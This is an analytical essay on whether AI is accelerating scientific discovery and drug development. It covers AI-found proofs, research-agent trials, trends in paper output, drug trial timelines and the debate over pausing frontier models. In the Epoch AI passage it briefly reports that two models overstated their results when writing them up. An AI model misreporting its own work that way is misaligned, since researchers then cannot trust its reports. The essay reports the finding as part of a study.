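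Sometimes the explanation comes with the result. In November, Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues published a faster way to find a minimum spanning tree, the lowest-weight set of links that connects every point in a network. Researchers had wanted such a method for decades. According to Aaronson, an OpenAI model supplied the main ideas, and the three researchers then checked and simplified them. Other computer scientists can read the paper and use it now. This smaller result may have been ahead of the Riemann proof on the fourth measure in early December.

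### Research that needs judgement

The case for very fast acceleration depends on AI that can do research by itself, including deciding what to try. AI research is the obvious place to test this because developers want to automate it first. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power. The two papers' authors then graded the agents' work.

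The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either research question, and the original authors rejected both results. A follow-up post, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, lists a lack of creativity and judgement among the things that held them back. This test is much closer to real research than an exam is, but two papers are a very small sample, and authors may prefer answers that resemble their own.

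In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results when they wrote them up. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method.

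Epoch's result casts some doubt on the idea that AI will soon master anything people can test. The models could not find a good training method, even though a method is easy to score once somebody has run it. One reason may be that each attempt uses far more computing power than checking a proof does, and a model limited to a few dozen attempts has to choose them well.

These test results look poor compared with the figures that companies publish on their own productivity. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. This figure measures tasks completed, and it rose while researchers were both using more AI and getting more computing power, so AI may explain only part of the increase. Even so, an agent that does the engineering can be very useful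 to researchers who choose good questions themselves. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed a stricter test, which was to work alone.

### More papers and narrower science

The largest study of AI use across science as a whole is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to identify research that used AI among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders more than a year sooner. But as scientists adopted AI, the range of topics they studied shrank by 4.6 per cent and their engagement with one another's work fell by 22 per cent.

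The individual gains are probably smaller than they look, because ambitious and well-funded scientists may be more likely to take up AI. A plausible cause of the narrowing is that AI works best where data is already plentiful, as Hassabis's conditions for a suitable problem imply, so scientists who use it tend to move towards the same well-documented questions. Most of the papers in the study came out before today's agents existed, and an agent that could collect new data might widen the range of topics again.

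Language models have had a more direct effect on the number of papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, followed authors on three large sites where scientists post papers before peer review. Once authors began to use language models, they posted about a third more papers on one site and over 50% more on the other two. Some of this increase is a benefit, especially to scientists who are not native English speakers. The researchers also found that polished writing was no longer a good sign of quality. Among papers written with AI, more complex prose was associated with a lower chance of publication in a journal, the reverse of the usual pattern. Editors and reviewers therefore have more papers to read and can no longer rely on polished writing to sort them.

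Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that extra output can harm science. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), they point out that the number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while by several measures progress stayed flat or slowed. They reason that if production isn't the bottleneck, producing more makes the queue longer. They compare this to adding lanes to a road when a tollbooth is causing the delay.

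They describe several ways this could happen. Researchers have limited attention, so in a crowded field they fall back on familiar work, and it is harder for new ideas to get noticed. AI also makes certain mistakes easy. An earlier review by the same two authors found 294 papers across 17 fields that were affected by leakage. In this error, information about the answers slips into the data used to train a model and makes the model look more accurate than it is. And when a model predicts well, researchers may lose the incentive to find out why something happens. Astronomers, for example, could predict the movements of the planets fairly well while they still believed that everything went round the Earth.

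The argument is persuasive about papers but weaker about solved problems. Nobody disputes that the Riemann hypothesis mattered, and its proof came from producing more attempts. Measures of scientific progress are also controversial, so the long slowdown may be partly an illusion. Both sides seem partly right. October's release solved hundreds of problems at once, but many mathematicians complained that the papers were hard to read. Progress then depends on how quickly people can absorb the results, perhaps with AI's help.

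### The materials study that MIT disavowed

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), seemed to settle much of this question. It described an experiment with 1,018 scientists at a large company's materials laboratory, where the company had supposedly introduced an AI tool to randomly chosen teams at different times. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44 per cent more materials, filed 39 per cent more patents and produced 17 per cent more new product prototypes.

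The paper offered the kind of evidence needed to show that AI speeds up discovery, since it compared similar scientists with and without AI and followed their discoveries towards products. Two eminent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it, and newspapers reported it widely. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the public site where it had appeared. The university did not explain further, citing student privacy.

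The disavowal removes a result that many people had used to argue that AI helps materials scientists, though it is not evidence that AI doesn't help them. The 44 per cent figure is now unsupported. The episode also shows how hard such claims are to check. Readers of the materials study had to trust data from an unnamed company, whereas anyone with a large enough computer can test the Riemann proof again.

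### How far this reaches biology

AlphaFold, one of AI's greatest successes, came in biology, but there is much less controlled evidence that AI helps with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners to carry out a series of standard laboratory tasks with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the core series, against nearly 7 per cent of those without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but all of these differences, including the one in completing the core series, were small enough to be due to chance.

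This trial used models from mid-2025, which are far behind those of late 2026, and it tested whether beginners could follow known procedures. An experienced biologist might get much more from a newer model. To find out, someone would have to give AI to some working laboratories, withhold it from others, and compare their discoveries over several years.

AI has had clearer success at improving procedures that biologists can test quickly. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had made a standard method for copying DNA 79 times as efficient by suggesting changes that scientists at the company Red Queen Bio then tested. The result is a good sign for the many parts of biology where an experiment takes days and gives a clear number. But a better procedure is still some way from a new understanding of a disease, and a company testing its own model has an interest in choosing a task that suits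 the model.

The evidence strongly supports the claim that AI is speeding up discovery in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It supports a narrower claim in theoretical physics, where AI speeds up calculations, and in AI research, where it speeds up engineering. In biology, the evidence indicates that AI speeds up well-defined tasks whose results can be tested quickly. It does not yet support Amodei's forecast of ten times as many great discoveries, though the best models are too new for their effect on biology to be visible.

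Even if AI makes the thinking in a biology project much faster, the project may take only a little less time. Suppose a project spends 30 per cent of its time on reading, planning and analysis, and the rest on growing cells and running experiments. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast but does not speed up the rest, the whole project goes only about 1.4 times as fast. To do much better, AI would have to speed up the experiments too or make many of them unnecessary, as Amodei expects. Labs could complete more projects by running more at once, but they would need far more space, equipment and money.

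## From discovery to treatment

One premise of the faster-science argument is that discoveries soon become treatments. A new drug usually takes more than a decade to get from an idea about a disease to a pharmacy, and most of that time comes after the discovery. As of August 2026, no drug that its makers credit to AI had reached the market, according to the AI news site Transformer.

### From target to approval

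Drug developers start with a target, usually a protein involved in a disease. They look for a molecule that acts on it, adjust the molecule until it could work as a medicine, and test it in cells and animals. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, puts the usual time from choosing a target to the first human trial at three to six years.

Trials then run in three phases. Phase I checks whether the drug is safe and how the body absorbs it, usually in a small group. Phase II tests whether it works in patients and at what dose. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people. If the result is good, the company applies for approval from a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

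The median time from first human trial to approval was 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials and collects data on them. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) gives 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024, so trials were slower in 2025 than in either earlier year, even as drug companies were taking up AI. Much of the time goes on organisation. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, and the gaps between trials grew by three months.

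Most drugs that enter clinical trials fail. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* reports that between 2014 and 2023, 47 per cent of drugs passed Phase I, 28 per cent of those passed Phase II, and 55 per cent of those passed Phase III. Regulators approved 92 per cent of the drugs that companies submitted. Multiplying the four rates gives 6.7 per cent, or one approval for every 15 drugs that enter trials. Earlier analyses usually put the figure at about 10 per cent, though *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) criticises their methods and short timeframes.

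Phase II is the hardest step because it is often the first real test of whether acting on the target helps patients. A molecule can act on its target as designed and still leave the disease unchanged. Companies also drop drugs for commercial reasons, such as when a rival's drug looks better. Success rates have been falling, partly because companies are attempting harder diseases and partly because better measurements let them abandon weak drugs sooner, which saves money.

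### What a tenfold speed-up in discovery would do

A simple formula gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the total time taken by the part that AI speeds up, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole process becomes. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law.

Suppose that discovery and animal testing take five years, and trials and review take nine. Then p is 5/14, or about 0.36. If AI makes discovery and animal testing ten times as fast, the five years become six months and the total falls from 14 years to 9.5, so S is about 1.5. Even if they took no time at all, the nine years of trials and review would remain, and S would be less than 1.6. The table adds two cases in which trials also get faster.

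| Discovery | Trials and review | Total | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 9 years | 14 years | None |
| 6 months | 9 years | 9.5 years | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 4.5 years | 5 years | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 1 year | 1.5 years | 9.3 times |

The last row is close to Amodei's assumption of about a year per drug. His forecast of a century of medical progress in a decade therefore depends at least as much on faster trials as on faster discovery.

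### More drugs after the same wait

The formula measures only latency, the wait for each drug. AI could leave latency almost unchanged and still greatly increase throughput, the number of drugs that arrive each year.

Companies launched 79 new drugs worldwide in 2025, and the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) forecasts 70 to 80 a year for the next five years, based on drugs already in late trials. Suppose that from 2027 AI triples the number of candidates entering trials, and they succeed as often as today's. At the current median pace, launches would stay near 75 a year for most of the following decade and then rise to about 225, an enormous benefit to people who are ill in the 2040s.

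Three times as many candidates also need roughly three times as many trials, and the doctors, patients and money to run them. Trial capacity isn't obviously growing. Muscara and Noll (2026), in *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report*, counted 4,364 industry trials that finished or reached their main goal in 2025, 11 per cent fewer than the year before. Companies already have plenty to test. BioSpace's *Pharma Pipeline Stalls for First Time in Decades* reports 9,036 cancer programmes in development in 2026, even after a fall of about 5 per cent.

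The other assumption, that candidates will succeed as often as they do now, could be wrong in either direction. AI might produce many molecules aimed at poorly understood targets, and most of these molecules would fail. But if it helped researchers choose better targets and the Phase II success rate doubled to 56 per cent, about 13 in 100 drugs would reach the market instead of 7. Companies could then launch twice as many drugs without running more Phase I or Phase II trials, although they would need twice as many Phase III trials.

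### AI-designed drugs in trials

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the most advanced drug for which AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. It is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico's software identified the protein TNIK as a target, which few researchers had considered for this disease, and generated a molecule to block it.

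In a Phase IIa trial in China, 71 patients took a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. The main aim was to check safety, and side effects were about equally common in every group. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that patients on the highest once-daily dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on the placebo lost 20.3 millilitres. The result is promising because existing drugs slow the disease but don't reverse it. However, the groups averaged fewer than 20 patients, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years.

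Insilico launched the Phase III trial, which will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks, in July 2026. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that the company expects to enrol the last patient in November 2028, see results in December 2029 and receive approval in September 2030. Enrolment alone would take more than two years. If survival rates stay the same, more than half of the people diagnosed when the trial was launched will have died before the drug is approved.

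Insilico found the target at the end of 2019, so the whole process would take a little under 11 years if everything goes to plan, about 1.3 times as fast as the 14 years in the example above. The company says it usually takes 12 to 18 months to get from the start of a project to a candidate molecule, while others take two and a half to four years. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after that, "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

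Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of AlphaFold, has no trial results yet. In 2024 Hassabis expected its first AI-designed drugs to enter trials by the end of 2025, but the target slipped to the end of 2026, according to Agent Scout (2026). The company's president said in April that it was "gearing up to go into the clinic" with drugs for cancer and immune diseases. Fortune (2025) reported that it raised $600 million in 2025, and Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced another $2.1 billion in May, partly to move its candidates forward. A year's delay is common in drug development and doesn't mean the molecules are bad, but the company with perhaps the best AI for protein structures still needed at least five years from its founding to reach a first trial.

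Other AI-designed drugs have failed. Recursion's REC-994 had little effect in its trials. BenevolentAI's lead drug did not work, and the company cut 30 per cent of its staff. Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of that type were not very effective. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that another early AI-designed drug, DSP-1181, seemed safe in Phase I, but its developers dropped it.

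Failure is normal in drug development, so it is more useful to compare success rates. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* reports the results of Jayatunga and colleagues, who studied drugs from more than 100 AI-focused biotech companies. In *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, Roland (2026) describes a newer comparison among small companies.

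| Stage | Whole industry, 2014–2023 | AI-discovered drugs (Jayatunga) | AI-enabled programmes at small companies (Roland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47% | 21 of 24 | 75% |
| Phase II | 28% | 4 of 10 | About the same as similar companies without AI |
| Phase III | 55% | No figure | Too few to analyse |

The Phase I advantage appears in both datasets and is too large to be luck alone. The Phase II figure is much less certain, since four successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 12 to 74 per cent. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review from October 2026, interprets the pattern as a sign that AI is good at designing safe, well-behaved molecules but does not yet identify which targets will help patients.

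Even the Phase I advantage may not all be due to AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on familiar targets and familiar chemistry, where safety problems are rarer. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely and supply much of the data themselves. If the advantage is real and success rates in later phases stay the same, raising Phase I success to 75 per cent would mean that about 11 in 100 drugs reach the market instead of 7, a large improvement for the industry but far short of a tenfold one.

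### The reaction to Anthropic's claim

In November 2026, Amodei told investors that four kinds of disease would be gone in less than a decade. Doctors and drug developers responded within days. Constantin reported that Karl Lauterbach, the former German health minister, said curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was impossible. The cardiologist Eric Topol also used the word "impossible", though he called himself very optimistic about what AI would do for health. He had made a similar objection before, telling an interviewer that there was "no precedent" for new drugs changing everything in five or ten years (Huffington, 2026, *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype*).

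The most specific reply came from David Ricks, head of the drug company Eli Lilly. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces his post. Ricks thought the outcome would be amazing but unlikely, because biology was still largely unknown and "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent", meaning the part that takes longest. He expected steady, incremental progress. Ricks is hardly an opponent of AI, since Lilly signed a research deal with Isomorphic Labs in 2024.

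Others were harsher. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called such timelines "complete BS". According to Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, he said that Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI firms and that none had produced a viable drug by itself. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, compared Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes, whose company Theranos sold blood tests that did not work. The comparison is unfair because Holmes misled people about a product that supposedly existed, whereas Amodei made a forecast, which anyone can check against the published timelines.

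On those timelines the forecast looks very unlikely. A drug that entered its first trial on the day of the video would, at the median pace, win approval in late 2036, just as the forecast's decade ended. To end all four diseases in time, the drugs would have to be in trials already, or trials would have to become much faster. In a post that Marcus quotes, Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer drug company, suggested the more realistic goal of making advanced cancer a chronic condition, as HIV now is for many people.

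Ricks's remark about the blank map is a separate objection, and faster trials would not answer it. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty points out that biologists still can't reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in a bacterium, which is one of the simpler questions they could ask. Amodei's answer is a virtual biologist that would run the missing experiments. The objection about trials is harder for him to answer because much of their pace depends on the human body.

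### Could a trial take one year?

Amodei had already answered the point about trials by arguing that drugs that work well need smaller, faster trials. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he supposed that trials of better drugs might take one year.

The number of patients needed to detect a drug's effect is inversely proportional to the square of that effect, so a drug that works twice as well can be tested on about a quarter as many people. But a smaller trial isn't always shorter. The COVID-19 vaccine trials enrolled tens of thousands of people and still finished quickly, because the vaccines worked well and many people were catching the virus. When a drug prevents something rare or slow to develop, researchers have to wait for cases to appear in the group that doesn't get the drug.

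In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, the scientist Ruxandra Teslo makes this case with osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of older people. Experiments on rats predict the effects of osteoporosis drugs unusually well, so almost 84 per cent of their Phase III trials succeed, compared with about 58 per cent across all diseases. But fractures are infrequent, so these trials typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development. Teslo concludes that confidence in a drug does not by itself make it faster to prove that the drug works.

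Her example partly supports Amodei, since a trial could use far fewer people to show that a drug prevented nearly all fractures. Safety is a bigger problem for his argument. However well a drug works, a trial must give it to about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one person in a thousand. Regulators might accept a smaller trial for a drug that treats a fatal cancer, but they would be much less willing to do so for a pill that healthy people take for decades to avoid Alzheimer's disease.

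Amodei's second reply is that better prediction will prevent failures. In his June 2026 essay, he expects AI to forecast whether a molecule is toxic and which dose to give, making some animal experiments and parts of some trials unnecessary. The Phase I results make this plausible for safety. Teslo objects that a higher success rate is not the same as a faster trial. This is true of a single drug, but a higher success rate can still lead to a treatment for a disease sooner. If researchers have to learn from each failure before trying again, halving the number of failures brings the first success years closer. This could matter a great deal for Alzheimer's disease, where almost every drug has failed.

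For that to happen, AI has to predict whether a drug will work, and the Phase II results give little sign that it can. It also lacks most of the data it would need to learn from. Most models for drug discovery train on experiments with cells and animals, which often mislead researchers about people. Better models need more human data, which arrives only as fast as trials now produce it. Teslo therefore wants many more small, early trials, mainly to learn from. She points to Australia, where an ethics committee can approve most of these trials without a separate review by the regulator. People in the industry told her that trials there start about twice as fast as in the United States.

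Amodei's third reply is that governments can change the rules. He concedes that without reform AI "will simply jam or overload this system", which is close to what his critics say. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting a computer simulation in place of an experiment. He also wants more surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about, such as bone density for fractures.

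Surrogate endpoints can save years. According to a 2015 study that Teslo describes, the FDA accepts them in about 92 per cent of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours, and companies invested more than twice as much in blood cancers. But somebody has to show that the measurement predicts the outcome, or patients may take drugs that improve the measurement but not their health. Getting bone density accepted for osteoporosis trials took 12 years. The delay arose because companies held the trial data separately, nobody had much reason to pay for the work, and the approval process was long and unclear, not because of the science.

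The FDA has drafted guidance on how companies may use AI in their applications. In October 2026 ARPA-H, the US agency for ambitious health research, launched the SURPASS programme to remove some of the barriers that slow trials, as The Cancer Letter's *ARPA-H launches SURPASS program to accelerate clinical trials* (2026) reported. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, sensibly proposes that regulators state what uncertainty each requirement is meant to resolve, accept validated models or smaller studies where those can resolve it, and insist on a randomised trial where nothing else will.

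Changing the rules is probably the most promising of Amodei's three answers, but it also depends least on AI. In the example of the 14-year drug, halving the nine years of trials and review without speeding up discovery would bring the total down to 9.5 years, the same total as making discovery ten times faster.

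## Whether the promised science needs frontier models

If AI companies stopped training more capable general models, AI could still contribute more to science in three ways. Scientists could build specialised models, such as AlphaFold, which learn from one kind of data to do one kind of task. They could make wider use of existing general models. And governments, charities and companies could spend more on the data, laboratories and trials that turn a good prediction into a treatment. Anyone who says that science needs frontier models has to show that these alternatives, even together, would produce much less scientific progress or take much longer to produce it.

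### Aguirre's separability argument

Anthony Aguirre makes the fullest case for the alternatives in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that people can pursue cures for disease without building autonomous general intelligence. In his account, full AGI combines high levels of autonomy, generality and capability. Tool AI, his alternative, does assigned tasks under human direction and usually lacks at least one of these properties. AlphaGo, for example, was extremely capable but could only play Go.

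Aguirre argues that scientists need better tools rather than digital replacements, since physics already has physicists and medicine has biologists and chemists. AlphaFold suggests that such tools can be built with relatively little computing power. By his figure, it took about one hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4. He also quotes Michael Webb, an economist who used to work at DeepMind. Webb thought that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" even if nobody ever trained a bigger one.

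Aguirre concedes that curing all diseases will take longer without AGI, and he calls this "a real cost". He claims that tools would eventually provide almost everything people want from AI, which is compatible with the companies' claim that AGI would provide it sooner.

A pause on frontier development would also stop some systems that Aguirre does not rule out. He objects to systems that are autonomous, general and at least as capable as people. Frontier development includes any model more capable than existing ones, and some of those would still be tools by his definition. Even if he is right that medicine doesn't need AGI, it might still need the next general model.

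Other advocates of tool AI face a similar problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would estimate how likely competing theories are and suggest experiments to tell them apart. It would then use the results to update its estimates and suggest further experiments. The system would not need goals of its own, but it would have to reason well about theories in many fields, so building a good one might require frontier development.

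Parmy Olson, a technology columnist, suggested in the Taipei Times that developers give up on AGI and choose measurable aims, such as reducing medical diagnostic errors by 30 per cent. A hospital could check whether a system had achieved that, and existing models might be enough. But improving diagnosis with known methods is a different benefit from finding a new cure. Mocle (2025) argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* that humanity's greatest problems come from a lack of political will and badly allocated resources rather than a lack of intelligence. This argument has the same difficulty, because it fits hepatitis C, which doctors can already cure, much better than Alzheimer's disease.

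### Specialised models against general ones

Besides systems like AlphaFold, specialised models include language models with extra training in a scientific subject, and the evidence on these is mixed.

*Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of research on such models, found that small specialised ones often outperform much larger general ones within a single discipline. A general model uses much of its capacity for casual conversation and many languages, which a chemist may not need. Developers can also train a specialised model on problems whose answers are clearly right or wrong.

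*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) found the opposite when it tested how well models reason about real experimental evidence, including images. The four science-specialised models averaged 25.0 per cent, against 37.3 per cent for 24 general ones. These averages mix models of different quality, and the best specialised model, at 29.0 per cent, beat several middling general ones. Both findings could be right, because extra training in chemistry helps with questions that resemble the training material but may not help a model connect an image with the details of an unfamiliar experiment.

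*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison. It compares its developers' large general model with a specialised biology model trained on the same underlying data. On a task about how brightly proteins glow, the general model scored 78.14 and the specialised one 2.57. On a task about protein function, the scores were 72.70 and 19.79. The developers had rewritten the data in more fluent language for their own model, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the gaps are so large that general ability probably helped the model learn more from the same biological data.

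These results are a problem for anyone who wants to replace general models with specialised ones, but they do not show that science needs frontier models. A general model can be large and useful without being the most capable. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) points out that general models can also run specialised systems as tools. During a pause, a biologist could still ask an existing general model to plan a study, send the protein questions to AlphaFold and interpret the answers. The next frontier model should be compared with that combination.

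### What general models add

The best evidence for the frontier premise is the mathematics of 2026, because general models produced the famous proofs without anyone having to build a special system for prime numbers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 458* that AI's successes in different fields "stem from a common underlying technology", so improving that technology advances many fields at once. This makes Webb's remark look less convincing. GPT-4 might have supported decades of economic growth, but if frontier training had ended with it, mathematicians would probably not have the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026.

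Defenders of frontier development say that the hard problems in biology require reasoning across many kinds of evidence. Someone looking for the cause of Alzheimer's disease has to weigh genetic studies, brain scans, experiments on mice, failed trials and thousands of papers that disagree. A specialised model might handle one of these very well, but defenders argue that only a general model could consider them all together. They can also point to the average of 37.3 per cent in *Science Edge Evaluation*, which leaves a lot of room for better general models.

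It is less clear that simply making models bigger would close that gap. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) tested models on research scenarios in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, and found diminishing returns from larger models and longer reasoning. The best models from different companies shared the same weaknesses. Yet models were already useful in many research projects, including some where they had scored badly on the individual steps. The study predates the breakthroughs of 2026, so it is weak evidence about the latest models, but it suggests that a newer model's higher score on a general test may not bring an equal gain in discovery.

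Specialised models also draw on general ones. AlphaFold 2 relies on attention, a technique that researchers first developed for translating languages, and OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind by adapting a frontier model. Aguirre notes that developers often distil small specialised models from larger ones, which means training them on the larger models' outputs. So some of the tools he wants exist because of frontier work. But most of that work is finished, and scientists could keep using its methods during a pause, losing only those that the next generation of general models would have produced.

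The last argument, which Fortune attributes to Hassabis, is that Google needs commercial success to keep offering resources like AlphaFold for free. A company could still sell its existing models during a pause, but investors also value it for the models they expect next. If its value fell, it could have less money for research.

Emilia Javorsky, the physician who disputes the cancer promise, told the Center for Humane Technology that companies would spend more than $540 billion on building advanced AI and its infrastructure in 2026, while the budget of the US National Cancer Institute was $7.2 billion. One per cent of the AI spending would equal three-quarters of the institute's budget. The comparison supports both sides, because frontier companies could pay for a great deal of science with a small share of their money, but they now spend very little of it on cancer. Stopping them wouldn't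 move the money to cancer research, because investors provided it in the hope of a profit.

### Data, instruments and trials

Javorsky would start with data. AlphaFold depended on the Protein Data Bank, a shared collection of known protein structures. She wants more projects like UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for about 20 years, collecting scans and detailed blood measurements. Researchers are now using ordinary machine learning on these records to predict Alzheimer's disease years before symptoms appear. She says the United States lacks a national collection that lets researchers easily use cancer genetic data and images together.

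In *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data*, the biologist Alex Plesa (2026) argues that collecting more of the same data would not be enough. Plesa writes that the best way to study a white blood cell chasing bacteria is to kill it and measure 20,000 things about it, once. Existing instruments can be fast, broad or harmless to the cell, but none is all three. A more capable model could not recover what the cell did next if nobody measured it, though it might help someone design a better instrument.

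Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about clinical trials, thinks the priority is testing treatments in people. In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, Teslo (2026) points out that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell for decades while scientific tools became far more powerful. She also describes a baby, known as KJ, whose life doctors saved with a gene-editing therapy made just for him. His doctors know how to do the same for other children, but manufacturing costs, partly due to regulation, make it hard to repeat. Within a decade, Chinese companies' share of big Western drug companies' licensing deals rose from zero to more than half, which Teslo takes as evidence of what faster trials can do.

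KJ's case is the most persuasive of these because knowledge clearly isn't what's lacking. The falling number of drugs per dollar is harder to interpret. Researchers may have found the easy drugs first, in which case the decline would have been steeper without better tools.

### Pass-through: two examples

These disagreements affect pass-through, and so how much a pause would cost patients:

Pass-through = delay in benefits / delay in frontier development

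Suppose researchers need the result of an earlier trial and a new frontier model before they can begin the final trial of a treatment. The model will use the result to work out which patients to treat. The result is due in October 2028 and the model in January 2028, so without a pause the model arrives nine months before the result. A one-year pause moves the model to January 2029, so the final trial starts three months late and pass-through is 25 per cent. A six-month pause would not delay the final trial.

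Now suppose that nobody knows what to target in a disease and that finding out requires a more capable model. If the model is due in January 2028 and laboratory work and trials take another ten years, the treatment arrives in January 2038. A one-year pause delays the treatment by a full year, to January 2039, which is a pass-through of 100 per cent.

| Length of pause | Delay if the model would have waited nine months for a trial | Delay if the model supplies a missing capability |
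|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | 6 months |
| 1 year | 3 months (25%) | 1 year (100%) |
| 3 years | 2 years 3 months (75%) | 3 years (100%) |

The ten years of slow research and trials in the second example don't reduce pass-through at all. If a discovery comes later, the trials that follow it start later too. People who oppose a faster race sometimes argue that a pause would hardly matter because trials take so long. That follows only if the work would have had to wait anyway, for a trial result or a place in a queue.

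Drug candidates often have to queue, because companies already have thousands of cancer programmes competing for patients and doctors. If a new model only adds candidates to the back of a long queue, delaying the model changes little for years. But the model might find a drug good enough to go straight to the front. Suppose one treatment in ten depends on the new model and arrives a year late, while the other nine arrive on time. The average delay is about five weeks, but people who need the delayed treatment wait the full extra year.

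A pause in training could even bring some discoveries sooner if it freed chips and developers used them to run existing models on scientific problems. A pause alone would not make developers do that. Clark asks whether society should reserve some computing power for science instead of leaving the market to allocate it.

### How to tell which case applies

Useful evidence would include how much of a model's scientific value is still unused when its successor arrives. If scientists have barely begun to use the old model, they could continue putting it to use during a pause in frontier development.

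A survey published in July 2026 suggests that many researchers still make limited use of AI. It covered 10,480 researchers in 117 countries and regions, according to *AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか* (2026), an article on the Japanese biomedical site BioMedサーカス.com. About three-quarters of the AI tools they named were general chatbots. While 45.4 per cent of researchers used their main tool free of charge, only 11.1 per cent had an institution that paid for it. They used AI most regularly to find information and polish their writing. At a drug-industry conference in London in April 2026, just 1 per cent of those voting named laboratory work as an area where AI was creating value. All eight senior researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted expected the scientific community's slow uptake of new tools to be a critical bottleneck.

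Low use does not prove that existing models have untapped value, however. A biologist may have tried one in the laboratory, found that it wasn't good enough, and need a better one. The estimates by Hebenstreit and colleagues allow for gains from better models. They thought that the general models of 2025 could roughly double the speed of biomedical research, while future ones might make laboratory tasks up to 25 times as fast and mental tasks up to 100 times as fast. But the laboratory figure depends on someone paying for robots and equipment, and the eight researchers doubted that AI would greatly speed up the design and running of experiments.

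An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving some laboratories the newest model with no extra help, while others keep its predecessor and get training, software support and staff to build it into their work. If the second group made as many useful discoveries over the next two years, poor uptake would be the main problem and a pause would do little to slow science. If the first group made far more, the new model would be providing something that support could not replace. Developers could run a cheaper version by giving an older model many more attempts at problems its successor has just solved.

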